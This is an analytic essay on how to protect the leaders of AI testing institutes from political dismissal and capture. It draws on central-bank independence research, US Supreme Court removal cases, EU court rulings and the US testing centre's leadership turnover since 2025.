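Staggering and long terms may slow a government down on paper without changing what the central bank does. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, made the best-known attempt to find out. They read the central-bank laws of up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, for four periods between 1950 and 1989. They scored each law on 16 points from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). Four of these concern the governor, meaning the bank's chief executive:

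| Rule | Scores 1 | Scores 0.5 | Scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of office | Over 8 years | 5 years | Under 4 years, or at the appointer's discretion |
| Who appoints | The bank's own board | The legislature | One or two members of the executive |
| Dismissal | No provision for it | At the legislature's discretion | Unconditional, by the executive |
| Other government posts | Forbidden | Allowed with the executive's permission | No rule |

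The governor's score is the average of the four component scores. A governor would score 0.71 if appointed by the cabinet collectively (0.25) for a seven-year term (0.75), removable only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and barred from holding any other government post (1). The director of Britain's AI Security Institute would score close to zero, because the position has no binding term or statutory basis and a ministry chooses who fills it.

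The scale measures only independence from government. A bank whose board picks its own governor gets full marks for appointment, even though this would help insiders who wanted to keep control. A law with no provision for dismissal also gets full marks, although the omission might leave a governor unprotected.

The governor's score makes up a fifth of the overall index. Half of the index concerns limits on the bank's lending to the government, and the rest covers who makes monetary policy and whether the law makes stable prices the bank's main goal.

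Because practice can differ from law, Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often governors changed. They reasoned that above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, or one every four to five years, a governor's tenure is shorter than a typical election cycle, which makes the governor dependent on whoever is in power. In Argentina, governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed, and they lasted about 13 months on average.

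In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. Money lost value an estimated three percentage points a year more slowly under a law like West Germany's, which scored 0.69 in the 1980s, than under one like Norway's, which scored 0.17. In developing countries, the law made no measurable difference, but the turnover of governors did. Money lost value about seven percentage points a year faster where governors changed every three years than where they changed every ten.

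Cukierman and colleagues think the likely reason is that governments in industrial countries generally keep to the law. The laws were much alike, with almost the same median score in industrial and developing countries. Turnover was also not very informative in industrial countries because it hardly varied there. Spain had the highest rate among them, at one change every five years, and more than half of the developing countries exceeded it.

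People often cite this study in favour of protecting central bankers, but it offers little support for long terms as such. When the researchers split up the legal index, the limits on lending accounted for the whole result in industrial countries, and the rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant. The length of the legal term was also only weakly related to how long governors stayed. Legal term length and the decade together explained about 7% of the variation in turnover.

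### Problems with turnover as a measure

A low turnover rate can mean that the governor is independent, or that the governor avoids conflict with the government. Iceland changed its governor only once in 29 years but had the highest inflation of the industrial countries. High turnover is also ambiguous, because governors can lose their jobs over inflation. Cukierman and colleagues compared each decade with the next and found that frequent changes of governor predicted higher inflation, and that higher inflation predicted more changes. They concluded that each contributes to the other.

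Later studies gave less support to turnover as a measure of independence. Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan (2001) compiled new figures for developing countries in the 1980s and 1990s. The link between turnover and inflation often disappeared when they controlled for other factors, and where it remained, it was due to a few countries with very high inflation. In a 2008 paper with Axel Dreher, they assembled data on the terms of central-bank governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. High inflation made it more likely that a governor would be replaced, and after they allowed for this, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries. Turnover is therefore more useful as a warning that something may be wrong than as a measure of an institution's independence.

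The legal indices also have a problem with causation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* explains that countries may create independent central banks because they want economic stability, so independence may result from that preference rather than cause the stability. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation could produce both the independent bank and the low inflation. The same might be true of AI. A country whose voters worry about dangerous models would probably protect its testing institute and also get safer models, so a comparison between countries could easily overstate the institute's effect.

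Independence probably still has some effect on inflation. Klomp and de Haan combined 59 studies in 2010 and found that more independence was associated with lower inflation, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Newer datasets cover many more laws. Garriga (2016) coded central-bank laws worldwide from 1970, and Romelli, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, traced five decades of reforms, most of which gave central banks more independence. Reforms are useful evidence because researchers can compare the same country before and after a change. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses a survey to weight each rule, whereas Cukierman and colleagues used their own judgement. However, all these datasets describe legal provisions, so they would not capture Argentina's custom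 of offering to resign.

### Regulators

Industry regulators resemble AI institutes more than central banks do, because they deal with companies that know more than they do. Hanretty and Koop traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulatory agencies in 17 West European countries, in fields such as competition, energy, medicines and food safety.

*Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* used data on 175 agencies worldwide to find out which legal rules tend to occur together and so reflect a common level of formal independence. A fixed term for the head, a ban on renewal and a ban on holding other public posts were fairly good indicators. The length of the term was a weaker one. Who appoints the head was such a poor indicator that the paper dropped it, although Cukierman and colleagues had given it a quarter of their score for central bank governors.

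They measured actual independence by combining the turnover rate with political vulnerability, the percentage of changes of government after which the agency got a new head within six months. They assumed that low values of both meant independence rather than obedience, and checked this against the 26 heads who had served for 12 years or more. Eighteen had led agencies where no head had ever left soon after a change of government, and the careers of the other eight showed no sign of subservience.

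Agencies with more formal independence were also more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection raised actual independence by about 0.2 on a scale where the agencies ranged from −2 to 1.9. A similar increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it by more than twice as much. Greece would have needed to match Norway in the rule of law and also adopt one of the strongest statutes in the sample to make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's. Hanretty and Koop are still fairly optimistic, because a parliament can rewrite a statute much more easily than it can change a country's respect for law.

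Even the modest effect is somewhat fragile. Without controls for the rule of law and other national conditions, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. When the researchers counted departures within nine or 12 months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence narrowly missed the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance. The study also covers only independence from politicians, so a regulator that always agreed with the energy companies could still score very well.

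### Central banks and AI institutes

The case for protecting central bankers from political pressure applies fairly well to the head of an AI institute. Governments gain from low interest rates before an election, and the inflation comes later. They can likewise gain from announcing AI investment now, while the harm from an untested model may come years later, under a different government. In both cases it makes sense to give some decisions to a person who doesn't have to think about the next election.

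The evidence on central bank independence applies less well to AI safety institutes. Every country publishes inflation figures, so researchers can check whether independent central banks do better. AI safety has no equivalent measure, and models might appear very safe because an institute had stopped looking for dangerous capabilities. Central banks also set interest rates themselves, while an institute like Britain's can only test, advise and publish. Central bankers mostly need protection from governments that want looser money, but the head of an AI institute also needs protection from developers, and researchers can learn almost nothing about that protection from turnover rates.

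These measures can easily mislead when applied to a new body such as the British institute, whose figures would fit a captured institute equally well. It had two changes of director in its first three years, a rate of 0.67 a year, about the same as at Brazil's central bank between 1950 and 1989. On Hanretty and Koop's method, Henry de Zoete's arrival in August 2026 would also count as a sign of political vulnerability because it came soon after a change of prime minister. But the founding director left for a promotion, and his replacement was an interim who would have been replaced under any government.

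Fourteen-year terms would also be a poor fit. Someone appointed in 2012 would have started ten years before the release of ChatGPT and would still have been in charge in 2026, when the models to be tested had little in common with those of 2012. A single term of six or seven years seems a better compromise for a director. It gives a four-year government somewhat more than an even chance of making the appointment, but no power to reward the person it appoints with another term. On a board of seven, staggered terms of similar length would delay a new majority but not prevent it. A new government would get its fourth seat after roughly two and a half to four years, and sooner if members resigned early. To keep the majority out of a four-year government's reach, the terms would have to last about ten years. (End dates matter less when outsiders don't fill the vacancies, as with Anthropic's trustees,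 who serve one-year terms but choose their own successors.)

The finding about lending limits may be the most useful one for people designing AI institutes. In industrial countries, lower inflation was associated with specific limits on how much the government could borrow from the central bank, while the governor's tenure seemed to matter little. The nearest equivalent for a testing institute would be a legal duty to publish its results by a fixed date, with narrow exceptions for security. Nobody has tested this analogy, but such a duty would bind weak and strong directors alike, and outsiders could see if the institute missed the deadline.

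## Removing a leader, and who enforces the limits

A seven-year term protects a leader only if nobody can easily end it early, so laws that create protected posts usually limit the reasons for dismissal. Such a limit restrains a president or minister only if somebody else can enforce it. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two officials whose statutes gave them similar protection, and both sued. One kept working throughout her case, while the other lost her post permanently.

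### Removal at will and removal for cause

Unlike removal at will, removal for cause requires a reason that the law accepts. American statutes usually list inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance (wrongdoing in office). Some use only the phrase "for cause" and leave the courts to interpret it. A disagreement about policy doesn't count under either wording. At a testing institute, that should rule out dismissing a director for wanting to publish a result.

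The list of grounds for removal often matters less than who judges whether one applies. A minister who alone decides what "neglect" means can treat any late report as neglect. A court is a better judge, as long as the minister can't replace the judges or ignore their orders. Procedure matters too, because a director who receives the charge in writing and has two weeks to respond can put the facts on record before leaving.

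If the dismissal was unlawful, a court may reinstate the leader, award money or do nothing. Only reinstatement does much for the institution, since compensation goes to the person and the successor keeps the post. Removal cases can take more than a year, so the interim order on who does the job in the meantime matters a great deal.

The director of Britain's AI Security Institute, as a civil servant, could probably take an unfair dismissal to an employment tribunal. The tribunal can order an employer to take someone back, but an employer that refuses only has to pay more. Ministers could in effect buy the director's departure. (A right to dismiss can also fail, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when it had to take back its chief executive within days.)

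### US law from 1935 to 2021

The US Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials, but impeachment is the only way it provides to remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster in Oregon, the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss executive officers without the Senate's consent.

Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* created a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and protects consumers. The law allowed removal only on the usual three grounds, and Roosevelt alleged none of them. The Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the commission's work was like that of a legislature or a court and involved no executive power. Humphrey had died by then, so his heirs collected his back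 pay. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection.

*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) narrowed the exception. The bureau had a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. A law firm under investigation by the bureau argued that this made the bureau unconstitutional. The Court agreed that Congress could not give this protection to a single director with substantial executive power, but it struck down only the protection and left the bureau in place. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission.

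In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the big mortgage companies, and refused to make an exception for an agency with narrower powers. President Biden dismissed the director that day. The shareholders who had brought the case wanted the Court to undo a deal that had cost them money, but the Court held that a director's excessive protection from removal did not by itself void the director's decisions. Ballotpedia describes both rulings as narrowing *Humphrey's Executor* without fully striking it down.

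These cases show that a regulated company can challenge its regulator's independence in court. A developer under investigation could argue that the head of an AI agency was too hard to dismiss. After *Collins*, the agency's order would probably survive, but the developer might still end up with a regulator whom the president could replace.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes the dismissal letters, which said their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities" and mentioned no neglect or wrongdoing. A federal judge ruled for Slaughter in July, but the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect in September while it considered the case, as the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official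 on FTC* reported. Bedoya dropped his claim so that he could look for other work.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. It counted the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases in-house and sue companies for penalties as executive. The majority reasoned that since executive power belongs to the president, he must be able to dismiss at will the people who use it. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

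The majority did not define the outer limits of executive power. It left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialist courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal, and said Congress may still set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. It did not address officials below the top rank or ordinary civil servants.

### Trump v. Cook

On the same day, the Court decided the case of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whom the president can dismiss at will under *Collins*, accused Cook of having committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the central bank. Less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online, the president posted that she must resign. Five days later he told her he was removing her for cause. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the bank's 111-year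 history.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to reject three government arguments about the president's power to remove a Federal Reserve governor for "cause". The government argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would qualify, and that even a governor removed unlawfully must stay out of office, though they might receive back pay later. The Court reasoned that accepting any one of these arguments would have left governors with little more protection than at-will employees.

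The majority set a "substantial threshold" for cause without fully defining it. Courts should ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether it shows unfitness or merely gives the president an excuse to find somebody "more congenial".

Cook stayed in office on a narrower ground. Under long-standing case law, an official who has a fixed term and can be removed only for cause has a right to notice and a chance to respond. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, some way to reply and a deadline, but the social media post telling her to resign provided none of these. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

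Cook could lose her post despite the ruling. The Court made no finding on the mortgage allegations, and the president may try again to remove her if he gives proper notice. She would then have to persuade a court that his reasons were insufficient.

Interim orders in other cases have varied. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) contrasts Cook with two members of the federal boards for labour relations and civil-service disputes, who had to stay out of office while they sued. The Court thought wrongly keeping them in power would do more harm than wrongly keeping them out. The head of the Copyright Office, however, stayed at work during her case. To get an order like Cook's, an official must show, among other things, that she will probably win, and the head of an ordinary regulator probably can't do that since *Slaughter*.

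### The options for an American AI agency

If Congress created an AI regulator that could license models or fine developers, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. The Federal Reserve is exempt from this rule because the Supreme Court majority saw it as a successor to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. The Congressional Research Service suggests that judges may look for similarly old precedents when other agencies claim protection, and AI regulation has none. Congress also couldn't rely on placing the regulator inside the Federal Reserve to protect its leaders. According to a footnote in *Cook*, the ruling does not cover new regulatory powers with only a weak link to monetary policy.

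A body that only tests models and reports to Congress has a better chance of staying independent of the president. The U.S. Supreme Court has distinguished the power to sue from "investigative and informative" powers that assist the legislature. The nearest existing model is the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. A similar AI testing office could publish its findings but couldn't give developers orders. It would also depend on Congress for its funding and its leader's job, so developers with allies on the relevant committee might be able to put pressure on it. An office inside the executive branch would have less secure independence, even if it had few powers. The dissenters in *Slaughter* list the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, among the agencies that may lose their independence.

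Congress could instead leave the US testing centre in the Commerce Department and limit the commerce secretary's power to dismiss its head. Older rulings allow some protection for "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the new ruling may have put this in doubt. Nobody yet knows whether a president could bypass the secretary and dismiss such an officer.

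The same analysis describes procedural rules that Congress may still impose, such as a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that requires a vote from the minority party. Because a president can now dismiss all the minority members, the law would have to count votes against the full number of seats; otherwise the remaining members could reach a supermajority on their own. But then an agency with too many empty seats could not act. The FTC had only two of its five commissioners at the time of the ruling, and a developer that wants no regulation would welcome an AI regulator with that many vacancies.

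Drafters should also plan for a court striking down the removal protection. Judges have usually struck out the protection and kept the rest of the agency, which gives the president control of every power that Congress meant for an independent body. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, asked whether Congress would have granted so much power had it known the president would control it. An AI law could state that its most dangerous powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection. That would keep the president from controlling those powers, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to sue.

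### The argument for presidential control

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to ensure that officials carry out the laws faithfully. He needs subordinates to do this, and the majority in *Slaughter* argues that he can be responsible for their work only if he can remove them. The majority relies heavily on the first Congress's debate of the question in 1789. James Madison described a chain in which the lowest officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. On this reading, the power to dismiss officials is part of the executive power, and Congress can no more restrict it than it can the power to pardon.

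The democratic part of the argument applies well beyond the United States. Voters can't dismiss a protected commissioner, and if the president can't either, he can truthfully say that he didn't control the commissioner's decision. Protection doesn't remove politics either, since the majority expects agencies independent of the president to become more obedient to Congress, which has its own favourites.

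The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes the case of one of the foundation's clients, Leachco, a small Oklahoma company that the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued for four years over an alleged product hazard. After an administrative judge sided with the company, the commission cancelled the ruling so that other companies couldn't rely on it, then dropped the case. The foundation is a campaigning group that filed a brief in *Slaughter*, and it picked a case that supports its position. Even so, it is hard to see how an ordinary voter could have held those commissioners responsible.

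Gorsuch adds that the supposed experts may lack expertise. Humphrey got his seat on the FTC after a failed Senate campaign, apparently because of his loyalty to the Republican Party, and he had close ties to timber companies that the commission had investigated. Gorsuch also argues that even real specialists have to trade one value against another when they make policy. The majority also argues that the other side's position has no natural limit. If Congress may protect the FTC whenever that seems reasonable, it could do the same for the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department.

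### The reply from expertise and continuity

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argues that the Constitution contains no general rule on removal, so she would leave the question to Congress and the president. They have been answering it together since 1887, when they created a railway commission whose members the president could dismiss only for cause. More than a dozen presidents accepted such bodies. The dissenters don't accept that these agencies were unaccountable, because the president still chose the members and usually the chair, and could remove anyone who neglected the job.

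Her practical argument is that some decisions need knowledge and impartiality, and that officials can't be relied on to resist someone who can fire them at will. A long fixed term gives members the time they need to learn a technical subject. Companies and citizens need rules that don't change with each president's friendships. Without protection from removal, an administration can use a regulator to punish its enemies and do favours for its allies.

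The dissent also explains why removal protection matters more than other safeguards. By law, no party may hold more than three of the FTC's five seats, but a president who can dismiss members at will can evade that limit by dismissing those from the opposing party. He can end a seven-year term after seven weeks. In principle, he could keep dismissing members until only the chair remained. Sotomayor also finds the exception for the central bank hard to justify, since political meddling is dangerous in other fields besides monetary policy.

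The dissent shows that protection from removal makes independence possible, but not that governments will give protected seats to experts, and the evidence on partisan appointments to European regulators suggests that they often won't. The majority's ruling settles American law for now, but its argument about democracy seems much stronger for some decisions than for others. How much risk to accept from a new model is a value judgement, but whether the model can help an amateur make anthrax is a matter of fact, and voters can't punish a president for hiding a test result they never hear about. It would therefore make sense to let elected politicians decide what to do about a finding, while protecting the people who run the tests and publish the results.

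### Two European cases

European Union law can put enforcement outside the control of the government that wants to remove a leader. András Jóri became Hungary's data-protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. At the start of 2012, Hungary replaced his office with a new authority under a different head, which ended his term almost three years early. None of the legal grounds for dismissing him applied, and the government said it was only reorganising.

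The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, because an EU directive required such supervisors to act with "complete independence". In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), decided in April 2014, the Court ruled for the Commission. It reasoned that supervisors may start complying in advance if they know the government can cut their terms short. Hungary was free to redesign the office, but it had to let Jóri finish his term, for instance through transitional rules.

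Hungary had objected that the only way to undo the breach was to dismiss the new head, which would in turn violate the new authority's independence. The argument is cynical but quite good, and it gets stronger the longer a case lasts. The judgment came five months before Jóri's original term would have ended, and he never returned.

Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, got a more useful remedy. In February 2018 the national anti-corruption bureau arrested him on suspicion of taking a bribe, then released him but barred him from his duties. The statute of the European System of Central Banks allows a country to remove a governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. It also lets the governor or the European Central Bank challenge the removal directly in the Court of Justice.

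Latvia argued that a temporary ban was not a removal. In *Rimšēvičs* (C-202/18), the Court disagreed, because governments could otherwise suspend governors to put pressure on them. It found that Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of misconduct, and it annulled the ban in February 2019, about a year after Latvia imposed it. Normally the Court only declares that a country has broken EU law and leaves the country to put things right, but here it cancelled the national decision itself. Rimšēvičs was still governor when his term ended that December.

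A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023, although he denied the charges. The Court of Justice had asked Latvia for evidence and received too little, but it had not declared him innocent. The case shows that strong protection sometimes keeps the wrong person in a post until the proof is ready.

The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, so a government that abolished its AI authority to get rid of the head could be accused of a breach like Hungary's. The Act doesn't use the words "complete independence", though, so the Court might demand less.

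### José Bustani and the chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects arsenals and chemical plants under a treaty, and some people hope a similar international body will one day inspect AI developers. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in 1997. In 2000, a year early, member states unanimously reappointed him for a second term due to end in 2005. The treaty forbade governments to instruct the director-general, but it did not say whether or how they could dismiss one.

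In early 2002 the United States decided to seek Bustani's removal. American officials accused him of financial mismanagement and a confrontational style. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty. Membership would have meant OPCW inspections there while Washington was preparing the case for war. Both explanations could be true, and no independent inquiry tested the charges before the vote.

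The United States first asked Brazil to recall him, although he did not work for Brazil. John Bolton, the American official responsible for arms control, then told him to resign, and he refused. In March the United States put a motion of no confidence in him to the organisation's executive council, but it failed to get the required two-thirds majority. The United States then called a special session of all the member states. It also threatened to withhold its contribution, which was 22% of the budget, when the organisation was already short of money.

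On 22 April 2002, 48 member states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions didn't count towards the required two-thirds majority, so the motion passed easily with the support of about a third of the 145 members. Governments that doubted the charges but wanted the organisation to survive could let the dismissal through by abstaining. Bustani lost his post immediately, and Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, replaced him that summer.

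Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it set aside the dismissal as unlawful because the member states had given vague reasons and denied him a fair procedure. The tribunal added that a fixed term protects the independence of the organisation as well as its head. It awarded him his lost pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages.

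Bustani won his legal case, but the judgment repaired very little. The tribunal did not reinstate him, and Pfirter had already led the organisation for a year. The invasion of Iraq had begun four months before the judgment. Iraqi membership might not have prevented it, but that was never tested. Future directors had also learned that a large contributor could get a director removed. The OPCW paid the compensation, not the government that had organised the campaign. If the members shared the €50,000 in the usual proportions, the United States paid about €11,000.

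An interim order might have changed this. If the tribunal could have kept Bustani in office for even three months while it examined the charges, the United States would have had to prove them or wait. But the United States could still have used its threat over the budget, and no employment tribunal could have stopped it.

### Getting round a ban on dismissal

The OPCW's members dismissed Bustani openly. A government that is barred from dismissing a leader can often abolish the post instead, as Hungary did. In 2013 Spain merged its telecoms regulator with several others, and the regulator's president and a board member lost their posts before their terms ended. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a merger alone did not justify removing them early unless the law contained safeguards for their independence.

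A body with an expiry date is even easier to abolish. President Jackson controlled only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, but the bank's charter was due to expire, and in 1832 he vetoed the bill to extend it. An AI institute whose statute lapses after five years would be similarly exposed, even if its director were hard to dismiss.

Forced resignation leaves the least evidence, because officially the leader chose to leave. A minister can threaten a director with an investigation, or offer a good reference and a payment for leaving quietly. A tribunal or court could examine the dismissals of Bustani and Cook only because both had refused to resign.

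Drafters can answer most of these methods, at least partly:

| Method | Clause that answers it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing or renaming the body | The sitting leader heads any successor for the rest of the term | The government can give the successor fewer powers |
| Merging it with another body | The leader keeps control of testing and publication inside the merged body | A new superior may control the staff and budget |
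| Abolishing it | Abolition needs a vote of the legislature and waits until the leader's term ends | The same legislature can repeal the clause |
| Suspending the leader | A suspension needs the same grounds and the same review as a removal | A court may take months to decide |
| Forcing a resignation | The leader must give reasons to a parliamentary committee and has 14 days to withdraw | A frightened or well-paid leader may say nothing |

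The law could also require that, if the head leaves early for any reason, the institute send all its unpublished results to the legislature or the national auditor within a week, with secret details in a confidential annex. A minister would then gain much less from dismissing the head to stop a report.

The most serious weakness of statutory protection in Britain is that an ordinary majority in Parliament can amend or repeal any statute. A law protecting the head of the AI Security Institute would therefore stop a minister from removing the director alone, but a government with a loyal majority could change the law. It would have to do so in public, with the director still in office during the debate.

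## Empty posts, acting leaders and changed reporting lines

Rules on dismissal offer no protection when the leader's post is empty. A government that wants a weaker institution can wait for the director to leave, then delay appointing a successor or appoint acting directors. It can also keep the staff in place but have them report to someone else. The US testing centre has had long gaps in its leadership since February 2025, and its staff were reportedly answering to the White House by November 2026, though the government's motives are much harder to establish than these dates.

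### The US testing centre since 2025

Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024, under President Biden. She reached agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that she left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. The director of the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had left a month earlier, so neither body had a permanent leader, as Fortune (2025) pointed out.

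NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, became its acting head, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's official profile, *Craig Burkhardt*. In slides from June 2025, NIST (2025) listed at least six more acting officials, including its chief financial officer and chief counsel. That month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced he would turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The institute doesn't seem to have had a permanent director to consult about the change, though one might have welcomed it.

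It is hard to establish who ran the centre from then until April 2026. The slides for NIST's 27 March presentation on its AI work introduced the centre through its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, and named no director (NIST, 2026). The technical work had continued, and the slides describe reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, tests of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents, and research on agents that cheat in evaluations. A testing centre can evidently do a good deal of technical work without a director, at least while nobody powerful objects to its results.

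In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), cited anonymous sources who said that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction. In both accounts the department chose Burns and dropped him almost at once, but only the anonymous sources blame the White House and explain why.

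Their explanation is plausible. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in a legal battle, according to MeriTalk. A government could reasonably refuse to let someone straight from Anthropic run tests of Anthropic's models, especially during a lawsuit. But Burns's LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, so ordinary vetting should have settled whether that ruled him out before his first day. Other qualified people from industry will have noticed how quickly the job can end.

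Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and later advised the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without publicly explaining it, but an unnamed official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The official also said that Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. If so, the search began before the resignation became public, which supports the official's account. In April, however, a department spokesman had called Fall "the next Director", and the statement Mitchell quotes did not describe the job as temporary. If the official was right, Burns, who stayed four days, was the only person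 since Kelly whom the government publicly chose as a lasting director.

Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST, and the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, noted that federal AI oversight now had no permanent head. Four months later, in late November, NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed no director.

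### Publication and the White House

The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. Nobody has established publicly who made the decision. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claims that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials gave the order in early June, supposedly to delay publication until the government had implemented a new executive order on AI security. This is weak evidence, since the source is an unsigned online tracker. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so any such order either took effect later or had exceptions. An exception for Chinese models would make political sense, because reporting their flaws would not embarrass US officials.

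Publication matters at this centre because most of its other work is not public. Its agreements with leading developers give it privileged access to models before and after release, and the two sides share results confidentially, according to NIST. Without published reports, outsiders can't tell whether the centre found nothing or withheld its findings.

The centre then got its third name in three years. In September the president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in other official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name too, so the order probably wasn't aimed at the centre.

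The change in its reporting lines could matter much more. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That account, carried by ABC News, relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement. The lack of a permanent leader is much better documented, because the Commerce Department announced it.

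There is a good case for bringing the centre closer to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it sits inside an agency within a department. Yet it is supposed to coordinate work on dangerous capabilities with the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, none of which has to listen to it. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described AI policy as the work of a small group that included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Cairncross, who had clashed with Bessent. A centre outside that group could write excellent reports that nobody with power reads. Supporters of the new arrangement hope it will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

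Critics want technical experts to keep their distance from politicians. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The centre already chairs a taskforce of national-security agencies, so coordination doesn't require White House supervision. The centre could send every result to the White House without letting anyone there decide which ones to publish. That would give it most of the prominence that White House supervision would bring, with much less risk.

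An informal arrangement is particularly hard to defend. If no document sets out what the White House may ask for, staff can't cite one to refuse a request. The Commerce Department remains formally responsible, so if a finding disappears, the department and the White House can blame each other. Priorities may also change with the people in the White House. In November the administration replaced Cairncross, who had implemented the June executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

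### Why acting leaders are easier to control

An acting leader usually has no term. Whoever made the assignment can end it by appointing someone else, without calling this a dismissal or giving a reason. An acting leader who wants the permanent job is also being judged for it on every decision. In January 2019 President Trump told reporters that he liked having acting officials: "It gives me more flexibility."

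An acting leader may also avoid the scrutiny that a permanent one would face. The Senate must confirm a director of NIST, for example, but an acting director can run the agency without a vote. The testing centre's director doesn't need Senate confirmation, so the Senate can't be the reason that the post is empty, and the Commerce Department could fill it at any time.

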